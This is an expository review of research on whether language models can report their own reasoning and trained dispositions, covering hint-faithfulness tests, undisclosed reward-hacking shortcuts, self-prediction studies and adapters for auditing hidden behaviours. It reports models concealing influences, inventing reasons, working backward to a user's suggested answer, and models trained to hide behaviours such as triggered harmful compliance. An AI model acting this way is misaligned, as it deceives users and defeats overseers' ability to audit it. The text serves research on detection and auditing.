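In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and then asked how it had got the answer. The model described the method taught in schools, saying it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9) to get 95. The researchers found that it had used a different method.

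The model computed the sum along two paths at once. One path estimated the size of the sum by combining "something near 36" and "something near 60" into "near 92". The other found the last digit by combining "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "ends in 5". The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This process did not carry a 1 from the ones to the tens.

To see these steps, the researchers built a replacement model that uses 30 million "features" in place of the original model's neurons. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 9. They traced which features contributed to the answer "95" and found the same features in the conversation where the model then described the school method.

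The replacement model only approximates the original, so the "6 + 9" feature was also tested in the original. In an academic citation, the model had to date volume 36 of a journal by adding 36 to 1959. Swapping the feature for a "9 + 9" feature changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

This is good evidence that the two parts exist, but weaker evidence that the model did no carrying at all. The tracing captures only a fraction of what happens inside the model, and it gives the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. One sum also can't show how often models misdescribe their arithmetic.

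Both methods give the same result for every sum when done correctly, so right answers could not have exposed the mistake. Wrong answers might expose it, because forgetting to carry makes a sum ten too low, and only when the ones digits add up to ten or more, while a poor estimate could make any sum ten too high or too low.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in separate ways. Training strengthened whatever calculations gave correct sums, while the model's explanations imitate those that people wrote. If so, the model would describe the school method regardless of how it added. "How did you get that?" can also be a request for a justification, and the model's answer is a fine one.

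In another case, the model's working was itself misleading. The problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't calculate unaided, and the user claimed to have got 4 as the answer. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backward, dividing 4 by 5, and gave the cosine as 0.8. Suppressing the features for the user's 4 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model changed its working to arrive at the new one. When the problem used a square root that the model could work out, it reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

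### Hints that change the answer

Like changing the user's suggestion, the most common test of written reasoning requires no access to the model's internals. Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023. They added cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that the cues changed models' answers but went unmentioned in the explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

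Young ran a version of the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. Suppose it chooses B.
2. It gets the same question with a hint towards a randomly chosen wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. If the model now chooses D, the hint counts as having influenced it. Otherwise, the case is left out of the score.
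4. Another language model reads the reasoning and judges whether it relies on the hint.

The score is the share of cases influenced by a hint in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. The models followed hints in 20% to 45% of runs on average and acknowledged them in 40% to 90% of the influenced cases. Larger models were not consistently better.

For each of five kinds of hint, the next table gives the percentage of influenced cases that two methods counted as acknowledgments. The strict method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The looser method accepted any text with certain keywords, such as "professor believes", and used three other models to judge the rest.

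| Hint | Strict judge | Looser method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 36 | 69 |
| A professor believes this answer | 54 | 97 |
| A metadata tag gives this answer | 70 | 60 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 78 | 81 |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79 | 88 |

The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in many of those cases the strict judge thought the reasoning reached D as if independently. A single rate of "faithfulness" therefore depends heavily on what the judge accepts. Young's strict judge gave DeepSeek-R1 a faithfulness rate of 75%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues' figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model. Even at 75%, a reader of R1's reasoning would miss the hint in a quarter of the cases where it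 changed the answer.

### Shortcuts that earned a reward

Training can also give a model a lasting habit of using hints. Chen and colleagues tested this by using reinforcement learning to make models rely on hints more. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Young reports that the models mentioned the shortcut in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that reinforcement learning can make models use such shortcuts more without disclosing them proportionally more often.

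Biddulph's explanation for the loan model's silence about nationality also fits this case, since a model that can copy an answer from a hint gets no extra reward for mentioning the hint. Rewarding the reasoning steps as well doesn't reliably help. The survey describes models that learned to write convincing steps unconnected to their final answers.

These are trained dispositions, like the preference for risk. But the risk experiments asked models about themselves in a fresh prompt, whereas Chen and colleagues looked at whether the model mentioned the shortcut while answering an unrelated question. A model that doesn't mention the shortcut could still describe it when asked. To test this, an experimenter could ask a trained model and a copy without that training what they do when a question comes with an answer key.

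A developer might still detect the habit at a rate of 2%. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of mentioning the shortcut, a developer who reads 100 answers has an 87% chance of seeing at least one mention (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). At 0.2%, the chance falls to 18%. The reasoning can therefore help a developer who reads a lot of it, even if it reveals little about why the model gave any one answer.

### Unable to say, or not saying

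A model may leave out a hint because it has no information about the hint's effect, or because it has information but doesn't report it. In many hint tests, the model clearly had some information, because it had already written about the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking but not in its answer to the user, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither.

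Young found a similar gap and describes it as systematic suppression. This interpretation goes too far, because the prompts told the models to select exactly one answer, and doing so doesn't require saying where the answer came from.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, removed that excuse by asking for the reason. They had three reasoning models make 50 kinds of list, each with one item that almost always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's own thinking that told it to leave that item out. The sentence gave either a mild reason (for Einstein, that pseudoscientific groups had exploited his name) or an outrageous one (that he was human, and the model hated humans). The expected items then appeared only 7% to 44% of the time, depending on the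 model and the reason.

The experimenters then asked why the item was missing. The table shows what percentage of the time the models gave the inserted reason as their own.

| Model | Mild reason | Outrageous reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35 | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71 | 18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 1 |

Otherwise, the models often made up a reason, for example that Einstein would have overshadowed the other scientists. The true rates are somewhat higher than these, because the experimenters asked the question after every list, even when it still contained the item. If DeepSeek-R1 admitted the mild reason only after lists that omitted the item, its rate would be 63% instead of 35%. The same assumption would raise its rate for the outrageous reason only from 5% to 7%.

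Qwen3-235B admitted the mild reason four times as often as the outrageous one. This is more likely to be because developers train assistants not to say things like "I hate humans" than because the model lacked access to the outrageous reason. Both sentences were in the same place in its thinking, so it should have been able to read one as easily as the other. The invented explanations are therefore better evidence of models not stating a reason than of models being unable to state it.

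In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) put hints in questions for 11 models, which mentioned the hints in only 20.7% of their answers. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. But the hint was still in the conversation when Mehta asked, so a model could have noticed it only then. In a separate test, when Mehta instructed models to look for hints and report them, they reported hints in 68% of questions that contained none. The 99.4% figure would be stronger evidence if Mehta had asked the same follow-up after questions without hints.

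Models can also fail to mention a flaw in their own argument. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested whether they recognise such flaws by showing them their own reasoning in a separate session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet marked a step as clearly illogical in all 13 cases where people had confirmed an illogical step, but also in 40 of the other 56. A model that flagged answers at that rate regardless of their content would flag all 13 only about 1% of the time, so Claude probably did recognise some of the flaws. But finding a flaw on a second reading doesn't show that the model had detected it while writing.

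### What a missing hint proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers have drawn the wrong conclusion from hint tests. Any short account of a large computation has to be selective, so an explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than false. It might correctly report the facts the model considered and leave out only what made those facts seem decisive.

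Researchers repeated the hint test on three small models, and at least 80% of the explanations failed. They then ran other tests on the failures, including one that replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. It did in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model, so some of the reasoning that failed the hint test had contributed to the answer.

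Another test measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the reasoning. The experimenters took reasoning that the model had written with the hint present but without mentioning it, and attached it to the original question with no hint. The indirect effect is the resulting change in the probability of the hinted answer:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | plain question, reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | plain question, reasoning written without it)

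For the professor hint, this was above zero for all three models on all three sets of questions. The hint alone had not settled the answer, and the reasoning had some effect on it.

But text can influence an answer without being an honest account of it. The loan model's reasoning strongly affected its recommendations but never mentioned nationality. A model that builds a one-sided case for D because a professor prefers D would also show an indirect effect. The result is therefore equally consistent with an incomplete explanation and a slanted one.

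Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one of k would mention the hint. If c of the n sampled explanations mention it, the chance is:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k explanations from n. For one model and the professor hint, this was close to 90% with 16 explanations. That sounds high, but a model that mentions the hint only 13% of the time would score about the same (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). The result shows that the model could mention the professor, even though it usually didn't. For metadata tags and for black squares marking an option, taking more samples made little difference in the small models, so they may have been unable to report those influences.

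The language model that judged whether explanations mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests using only explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

The hint changed the answer from B to D, so an explanation of why the model chose D is missing the most important part if it doesn't mention the hint, even though the rest may be true. Similarly, a model that followed the lizard rule but explained its label by describing the other four words would have failed to state its rule, even if its description was accurate.

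### Explanations that help predict the model

Researchers can also judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues proposed a measure based on this idea in 2026, partly because they think hint tests no longer work on the most capable models. They note that Anthropic stopped using the tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its recent models rarely followed the hints. However, Qwen3.5-27B, one of the newest models Young tested, followed hints more often than any of the others.

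In the new test, a model answers a question and explains its answer. For example, it might say that a patient probably has heart disease because of the patient's age. Other language models then predict its answer to a related question, such as one about a similar but younger patient. They do this once with only the original answer and once with the explanation as well. The measure is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes:

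gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Explanations improved predictions for every model, eliminating up to about a third of the errors. By this measure, raising accuracy from 80% to 85% eliminates 25% of the errors.

Some explanations can be seriously misleading despite an average gain. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it would not take an active step that caused harm. When the experimenters swapped the genders of the people involved, it chose the harmful step, and neither explanation mentioned gender.

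Claude's account of 36 + 59 would probably do well on this test, because anyone who believed it would predict the right answer to other sums. The test can show whether an explanation gives the right rule for a model's answers, but not whether the model followed the steps it described. It can also miss a factor that is the same in both questions of every pair. The experimenters noticed GPT-5.2's inconsistency because they had a pair that differed in gender. To detect a trained habit of copying answers from metadata, they would need pairs in which only one question had the metadata.

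## Whether a model knows its dispositions better than an observer does

A model's explanation can help people predict the model even if an outsider could have written an equally good one. To test for privileged access, researchers therefore compare the model with an observer, usually a second model. They give both the same record of the first model's behaviour and ask them to predict its behaviour in new cases. If the observer does as well, the first model's accuracy is not evidence of privileged access, because the record is enough to explain it.

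*Strangers to Themselves* ran a version of this test on ordinary, untrained dispositions. Models that read only an abstract description of a behaviour could barely predict how often they would show it (average correlation 0.04 with their measured rates). When they also saw their own measured history, the correlation rose to 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, predicting as an outside observer from the same history, reached 0.28. That model may be better than many of the others at interpreting such records, so the result doesn't rule out that they had private information about themselves.

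### Predicting the second character of an answer

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues provided the best-known evidence for privileged access. They described a prompt to a model and asked about the answer it would give, for example "What is the second character of your output?" They fine-tuned Llama 70B on such facts about its own answers, and GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama's answers. Then they swapped the two models' roles. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

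| Model being predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 36.6 |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one of them being the better predictor overall. Giving the observer more data didn't close the gap, as its accuracy levelled off at 35.2%. For GPT-3.5, however, the advantage was only 0.8 points.

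After a model had learned to predict its own behaviour, the experimenters fine-tuned it again to change that behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had memorised a description of itself in the first round of training would have kept predicting its old behaviour. The common-cause objection to the risk results still applies, since the second round could have changed the behaviour and the predictions separately.

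The advantage disappeared on some tasks. Models could not predict features of long outputs. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, the tendency to go along with what a user seems to believe (74.5% for self-prediction and 76.5% for the observer). Sycophancy is much more like a preference for risk than the second character of an answer is. The observer's high score suggests that self-prediction had no advantage here because a general tendency shows up throughout the record of a model's behavior, which leaves little for private information to add.

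*Would this change your answer?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on claims about how their own answers, and each other's, would change if the prompt changed. Each model did as well on the other's answers as the other did on its own. The paper notes that earlier results on hints are mixed, since Binder and colleagues found no privileged access there but Li and colleagues did in 2026. Both models it tested are also small, and the advantage in *Looking Inward* was nearly absent in the weaker GPT-3.5.

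### Working out the answer silently

A model could predict its own answers without examining itself. Suppose the hypothetical prompt asks for an animal, and Llama would answer "tiger". When asked for the second character of that answer, Llama can compute "tiger" internally and reply "i". GPT-4o would have answered "horse", so the same procedure gives "o", which is the wrong prediction for Llama. Training on Llama's past answers can teach GPT-4o some of Llama's habits, but not every answer Llama would give.

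Binder and colleagues propose that a model predicts its behaviour through self-simulation. This explains why models had trouble predicting long outputs, because a model can't compose a whole story internally before it writes the first word of its reply. It also explains why a model's predictions changed when its behaviour did, since a model that simulates its answers will simulate the new ones.

Singh and colleagues count self-simulation as privileged access, but not as introspection in their sense. The model uses its internal states to produce "tiger", as it does for any answer, but the process doesn't have to represent any fact about those states. They compare this to judging the sentiment of a review. A model has to use its internal states to do that too, but nobody would say it is reporting on them.

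If self-simulation is the mechanism, the result in *Looking Inward* doesn't seem to meet Song and colleagues' definition of introspection, although they cite the paper as evidence of privileged self-access. Their definition compares a model with any third party using equal or less computation. A third party can find out the second character of Llama's answer by giving Llama the real prompt and reading the reply, which takes about as much computation as asking the hypothetical question. The observer in the experiment did worse because it wasn't allowed to do this.

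The fairly narrow claim that survives is that a model can use its own tendency to answer in a certain way without first writing the answer down. In their 2025 paper, Binder and colleagues described their subject as "introspectively accessing facts about oneself" and distinguished it from the broader range of human introspection. Simulating one answer also falls well short of identifying a disposition. To report a preference for risk by this method, a model would have to simulate its choices in several gambles and generalise from them.

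### Grammar judgments and near-identical models

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used a stricter observer. Their test depends on the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every sentence. Take "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The model's direct preference between two such sentences, S₁ and S₂, is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

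The experimenters also asked the model which sentence was better English and calculated how strongly it favoured one reply over the other, which they called ΔMeta. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should follow its own ΔDirect more closely than it follows another model's.

But this could happen without privileged access. Two models trained on different text will learn different things about English, and each model's judgments will fit what it learned better than what the other learned. So the experimenters compared 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. These copies have almost the same knowledge of grammar but no access to each other's internal states.

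Once the experimenters controlled for similarity between models, they found no advantage for a model judging itself. A model's answers predicted its near-twin's probabilities about as well as its own, and predicted both poorly, with correlations no higher than 0.25. The models still answered the grammar questions accurately, so they had understood what was being asked. The result was the same when the experimenters asked which of two words better continued a text, even when the text was nonsense and had no right continuation.

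Song and colleagues found no advantage in their experiment on sampling temperature either. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models did no better than guessing when they judged the temperature used to generate a sentence, whether the sentence was their own or another model's.

### Why the two results can both be right

*Looking Inward* and the grammar study differ in their training, observers and research questions. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song, Mahowald and Hu tested models without this training. Self-prediction may be a skill that models can learn but don't ordinarily have.

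GPT-4o and Llama are also very different models. A model much more similar to Llama would probably output "tiger" too, so it might predict Llama about as well as Llama predicts itself. In that case, the advantage in *Looking Inward* would come from similarity rather than from information available only to Llama. Repeating the experiment with two copies of a model trained from different random starts could test this.

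Self-simulation might explain the rest of the difference. It gives a model the answer it would write, but a model never writes down the probability of a whole sentence, so simulation doesn't help much with the grammar questions. This explanation works less well for the word-prediction questions, where a model could simulate the next word and compare it with the two options. Lack of training better explains the results there. Song, Mahowald and Hu also caution that their result is null and that larger or closed models might do better.

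Two other studies found an advantage for self-knowledge without training models to predict themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne and colleagues, 2026) replaced a model's explanations with those of another model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped more in predicting its behaviour, even when the other model was stronger. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that models were on average better at predicting themselves than other models were at predicting them (p = 0.021). Neither study compared a model with a near-twin, and Mayne and colleagues deliberately took the replacement explanations from other model families. Both advantages could therefore arise because the other models were too unlike the model being predicted.

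### Training only the first word

Naphade and colleagues also tested whether self-prediction can appear as a by-product of ordinary training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to begin its answers with particular words from a list of 50 random labels. In a separate version, the label was the second word. They never trained the model to predict anything about itself. They then asked it "What will my first word likely be?" and restricted its answer to the 50 labels. It was better at choosing the right label after training than before.

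Naphade and colleagues explain this by association. Training links a question to a label, and the link still works when someone asks about the answer instead of asking for it. If so, a model can answer some questions about its own output without any special ability to examine itself or practice in doing so. They see this as a way for introspection to develop, because they define introspection as accurately computing some property of one's own output, and that definition allows the accuracy to come from an association.

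The experiment may show even less than that. Since the labels were random, the model could find the right one only if the prompt included the original question. It might then have ignored the request for a prediction and begun its answer as trained. That would produce the same word as a correct prediction, and the limit of 50 labels would hide any other sign that the model had misunderstood. A simple control would be to ask Qwen what first word a different model would use. If it gave the same label, it would not be describing itself. An observer that had seen the 500 questions and labels could also give the right answers, so the experiment offers no evidence of privileged access.

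### Noticing a concept that someone has just added

The strongest evidence that models can report anything about their internal states concerns momentary states. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, and in some trials added a vector representing a concept to them. When the vector represented text in capitals, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable". Singh and colleagues found that some open-weight models also claimed to detect an injection when the prompt told them that they were obsessed with something, so these models may have been detecting that something was unusual rather than that someone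 had changed their activations. Even if Claude's reports are genuine, they concern a vector that is active while the model answers. A trained disposition is stored in the weights and may have no effect on the activations until a relevant choice comes up.

### What each account predicts for an arbitrary preference

Privileged access, association and inference from general knowledge could each explain a model's accurate description of itself. These explanations are hard to tell apart when the disposition is familiar. A model trained to write insecure code could report that it does so because it has access to what it learned or, as Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest, because its original training text already linked such code with descriptions of insecure code. A model can also use general knowledge to report correctly that the price of cereal affects its choices.

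An arbitrary disposition makes it easier to distinguish a model's knowledge of itself from what an observer could infer. Suppose an experimenter trains one copy of a model to recommend whichever restaurant's name comes later in the alphabet, and a second copy to prefer the earlier name. Each copy then has to describe how it chooses, in a new prompt that lists no restaurants.

| Account | First copy's description | Second copy's description |
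|---|---|---|
| Privileged access | Prefers later names | Prefers earlier names |
| Association | Probably wrong, since earlier text rarely links such choices with talk of the alphabet | Probably wrong for the same reason |
| General knowledge | Food, price and location | Food, price and location |

The existing results don't all favour one account. GPT-4o's reports of random preference weights are difficult to explain by general knowledge, and there was no obvious association that could have produced them. But Ryd's models could not report the subtraction they had learned, as both association and general knowledge would predict. A defender of privileged access can reply that models have it for only some dispositions, but that account predicts very little until someone specifies which ones.

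Correct descriptions from both copies would not establish privileged access, because an observer who read the training examples would also spot the alphabetical rule. The model can show an advantage only where the training examples don't settle how it will behave. If no restaurant in the training data had a name beginning with a digit, two nearly identical models trained on the same examples might treat "21 Steps" differently. The experimenter could ask each model to predict its own choices and the other's. If each predicted itself better, general knowledge and the shared training examples could not explain the difference. Self-simulation could still explain it, so the experimenter would also need to ask each model for a general rule about such names and check that rule against many of its choices.

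## Adapters trained to make models report what they learned

Plunkett and colleagues trained models to report their preference weights more accurately. Two methods from 2026 extend this approach to behaviours that take a sentence to describe, such as inserting French phrases or playing down fire risks. In both, an auditor adds a LoRA adapter to a fine-tuned model before asking the model what it has learned.

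### One adapter for hundreds of models

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) began by making models whose behaviour they already knew. They fine-tuned copies of one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and gave each copy a different behaviour. For example, one brought up tidal pools in any context, and another always recommended the cheapest home. The collection has 682 behaviours in eight categories, six of which were used for the main adapter. The copies learned from examples alone. To make the examples, the researchers instructed a model to behave in the desired way, kept the answers in which it did, and removed the instruction.

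They then trained a single introspection adapter, shared by all the copies. Write M for the base model, Δᵢ for the small adapter that gives copy i its behaviour, and A for the introspection adapter. The symbol ⊕ means "with this adapter added", x is a question and y is the correct description. Training looks for the A that minimises

L(A) = −E[log p(y | x)], with p computed by M ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ A

The researchers pick a copy, add A to it, and ask a question such as "Are there unique behaviors you display only on specific prompts?" They measure how likely the model is to answer with the correct description, and adjust A to make that answer more likely. E is the average over copies and questions. M and every Δᵢ stay fixed.

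The adapter A can't store one answer for every copy, because the tidal-pool copy and the cheapest-home copy need different ones. If both get the same question, they differ only in Δᵢ. So when the adapter produces a correct answer on a copy it has never been trained on, that answer must come from the copy's own weights, unless the question reveals it or it is a lucky guess.

After this training, the models still often named behaviours they didn't have, so Shenoy and colleagues added a second step, direct preference optimisation (DPO). They sampled reports from model copies they had set aside, and a language model graded each report from 1 to 10. DPO then made the better report in a pair more likely relative to the worse one. The better report had to score at least 7 and beat the other by at least 2 points. For a model that adds a caution label to every sentence, the grading guide gives 8 to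 a report about protective gear and 6 to one about steel-toed boots, so training would favour the first. Other pairs contrasted the true description with descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

This step made correct descriptions more common. Shenoy and colleagues think it did so by suppressing invented ones, but they mostly measured how often a model named its real behaviour, which they acknowledge captures only true positives.

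### Results on AuditBench

AuditBench is a set of 56 fine-tuned models, each with one of 14 worrying behaviours, such as quietly promoting Russia's interests. Its makers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator talks to each model using an auditing tool, then makes ten guesses about what the model does. It succeeds if any guess is right.

Shenoy and colleagues report a 59% success rate with the introspection adapter, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best earlier tool that examines a model's internals. The six-point lead is modest, and a large improvement on one or two of the 14 behaviours could produce all of it, since each behaviour accounts for about 7% of the score. The 59% also measures the investigator and the adapter together, and an investigator with ten guesses can include several false reports and still succeed.

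The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. A model could meet this standard with one correct answer among many wrong ones, so the result doesn't show that the adapter was reliable, but it does show that the information was rarely completely inaccessible.

### Familiar and unfamiliar behaviours

Shenoy and colleagues also trained adapters for three sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on behaviours left out of training. With an adapter, the share of correct reports rose from 37.7% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% for the one with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed under 10% at every size and was no higher for the larger models, so they gained more from the adapter.

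These held-out behaviours came from the same categories as the training behaviours, and they may have been easier than the word "held-out" suggests. Two of the categories share many quirks. Some training questions also hinted at the answer, by asking about harmful tendencies or by describing the task in which the model followed its rule. The grading was lenient too. "I have issues with response length" counts as correct for a model that writes too much, although it would also fit a model that writes too little.

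Unfamiliar behaviours were much harder for the models to describe. When the researchers trained adapters for the 14-billion-parameter model on one category of behaviour, it described 20.5% of held-out behaviours and 1.9% of those in AuditBench. Training on seven categories raised the share of held-out behaviours it described to 64.4%, but the share for AuditBench levelled off at about 10%. Adding categories mainly helped the model describe behaviours in those categories.

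The mix of categories in the adapter's training set also affects what a model reports. In tests on Llama, adding harmless expert roles lowered the average rate of correct reports about misaligned behaviour in AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the many harmless examples taught the adapter not to expect harmful behaviour.

### Sixteen habits and no aim

One test model had 52 habits, all of which served to get high scores from a reward model, which grades answers during training. Across 100 general questions, it reported 2 of the habits without the adapter and 16 with it. One of the 16 had not been trained directly, but the model had generalised it from the others.

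The model never reported that it was trying to get high scores. This doesn't show that the aim was inaccessible, since the adapter had learned to describe one behaviour per model rather than a purpose shared by many behaviours. The model may also have had no such aim, only habits that happened to earn high scores. An auditor who read all 16 might still work out what they had in common.

Conditions were hard to elicit, as in the earlier experiments on triggers. Nine other models complied with harmful requests only under a hidden condition. The adapter exposed the compliance at least once in seven of them, but did not expose the condition in any of the nine.

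### A separate adapter for each model

An auditor who can see a model's fine-tuning data can use it to train an adapter, without needing a collection of models with known behaviours. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński train a new adapter this way for every model they audit. They call it a Stabilized Adapter for self-Report (SAR), the same adapter discussed earlier in connection with triggers. One of their test models answers in French when the prompt contains a rare marker and in English otherwise.

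SAR minimises a sum of three terms:

L = L_CE + λ_A·L_A + λ_S·L_S

The main experiments use λ_A = 1 and λ_S = 10.

L_CE is ordinary next-word training on 37 questions about the model's behaviour, each paired with the start of an answer, such as "Yes. One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I". None of them mentions French or any other specific behaviour. This term trains the model to talk about itself in English instead of refusing or switching language.

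L_A supplies the content. Kutsyk and Zieliński record the model's activations just before it answers its fine-tuning prompts, do the same for ordinary prompts, and subtract the averages to get a behaviour direction v. If h is the model's activation during its self-report, the term for one layer is

max(0, 0.2 − cos(h, v))

The penalty is 0.15 at a cosine of 0.05 and zero at 0.2 or above. The term therefore pushes the model to represent French internally when someone asks about its habits, but only up to that threshold.

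A push towards French might make the model answer in French instead of saying that it does, and L_S is meant to prevent this. It uses a second direction, s, which points towards describing a behaviour rather than performing it. This direction is taken from 168 pairs of answers with the same content. In one pair, one answer about the Moon mentions Spanish culture in English, and the other is written in Spanish. The term, max(0, τ − cos(h, s)), penalises activations whose cosine similarity to s is below τ, a threshold set for each layer.

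Kutsyk and Zieliński removed the terms one at a time for the French-switching model. The table shows how many of 100 questions produced at least one correct report in English, and how many of 500 answers were in French.

| Version | Questions with a correct report (%) | Answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 53 | 7 |
| Without L_CE | 0 | 498 |
| Without L_A | 16 | 1 |
| Without L_S | 19 | 0 |
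| Random direction in place of v | 0 | 0 |

The random direction failed, which shows that v contributes something specific to the behaviour. Without L_S, correct reports fell by about two-thirds even though the model hardly ever answered in French, so at this strength the term must help in some way other than preventing French answers. When the experimenters pushed harder towards v, L_S also reduced the number of French answers from 12 to 1.

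### One right answer in five

Kutsyk and Zieliński compared SAR with an introspection adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 questions and sampled five answers to each. A question counted as a hit if a language model judged that at least one of the five answers described the behaviour. The average hit rate was 0.66 for SAR and 0.39 for the introspection adapter.

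If the five answers to a question are independent, each needs only about a 19% chance of being right for the hit rate to reach 0.66 (1 − 0.806⁵ ≈ 0.66). In English, 57% of the French-switching model's answers described it correctly, but 89% of the questions got at least one correct answer. Counting hits makes sense for an auditor who can check several leads, but the hit rate is not the chance that a given report is true.

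The comparison is also uneven in both directions. Kutsyk and Zieliński saved each SAR adapter at several points in its training and mostly used the version with the most hits. They confirmed that versions chosen on half of the questions did equally well on the other half. However, a real auditor couldn't choose a version this way, because counting hits requires knowing the hidden behaviour. The 53% in the table comes from a rerun with a fixed stopping point, while the version they had selected scored 89%.

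The introspection adapter may also have had an advantage from its training data. It scored 1.00 on two behaviours but averaged about 0.19 on the other six models. A reconstruction of how its makers split their data suggests that they had trained it on both of those behaviours, although Kutsyk and Zieliński couldn't confirm this.

As a check on the judge, four people and two AI models rated a sample of the answers without knowing which method had produced each one. The next table shows the percentage of individual answers that correctly described each hidden behaviour, as estimated from their votes.

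| Hidden behaviour | SAR | Introspection adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in French after a marker | 57 | 4 |
| Inserts French phrases after a French cue | 30 | 100 |
| Phrases everything as a request for cooperation | 9 | 0 |
| Answers in the format of a computer terminal | 17 | 75 |
| Puts poison in fish recipes | 77 | 10 |
| Names former German cities | 40 | 15 |
| Gives false answers to trivia questions | 73 | 16 |

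SAR averages 43% and the introspection adapter averages 31%. Without the two behaviours that the introspection adapter may have trained on (French phrases and the terminal format), the averages are 51% and 9%. Each individual estimate is rough because it comes from only about 14 sampled answers, but SAR's advantage on unfamiliar behaviours is large.

The judge could be very lenient. When Kutsyk and Zieliński tried a third auditing method, Split Personality Training, on the French-switching model, the judge counted hits on 44 of 100 questions, but none of those answers mentioned French or France. Some were vague claims about behaving differently on different topics.

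### Confident reports of the wrong behaviour

An auditor can ignore a model's claim that it tries to be helpful, but a hallucinated report gives them a specific behaviour to look for that doesn't exist. The judge classed 59% of all answers with the introspection adapter as hallucinated, compared with 29% with SAR. For the models that switched to French or asked for cooperation, at least 99% of the introspection adapter's answers were hallucinated.

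The raters found a smaller difference. The rates were 59% and 35% by their votes, and 51% and 40% by the volunteers' votes alone. SAR therefore probably reduces hallucinated reports by between a fifth and two-fifths, rather than by half.

Even these figures don't count invented triggers as errors. If a model correctly says that it switches to French but wrongly says that it does so when a user greets it in Spanish, its answer counts as correct. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that both methods often produced such answers.

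### Reports that appear with the behaviour

SAR uses the fine-tuning data, so it might make a model repeat what is in the data whether or not the model has learned it. To test this, Kutsyk and Zieliński saved the French-switching model at five points during its fine-tuning and trained a SAR adapter for each version, using the same data each time. They measured how well each version had learned the behaviour by comparing how much French it used with and without the marker, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

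The behaviour score was 0 after 10 steps of training and 0.26 after 100, and at both points at most 8% of questions produced a hit. From step 120 onward, the behaviour score was at least 0.70 and more than half of the questions produced a hit.

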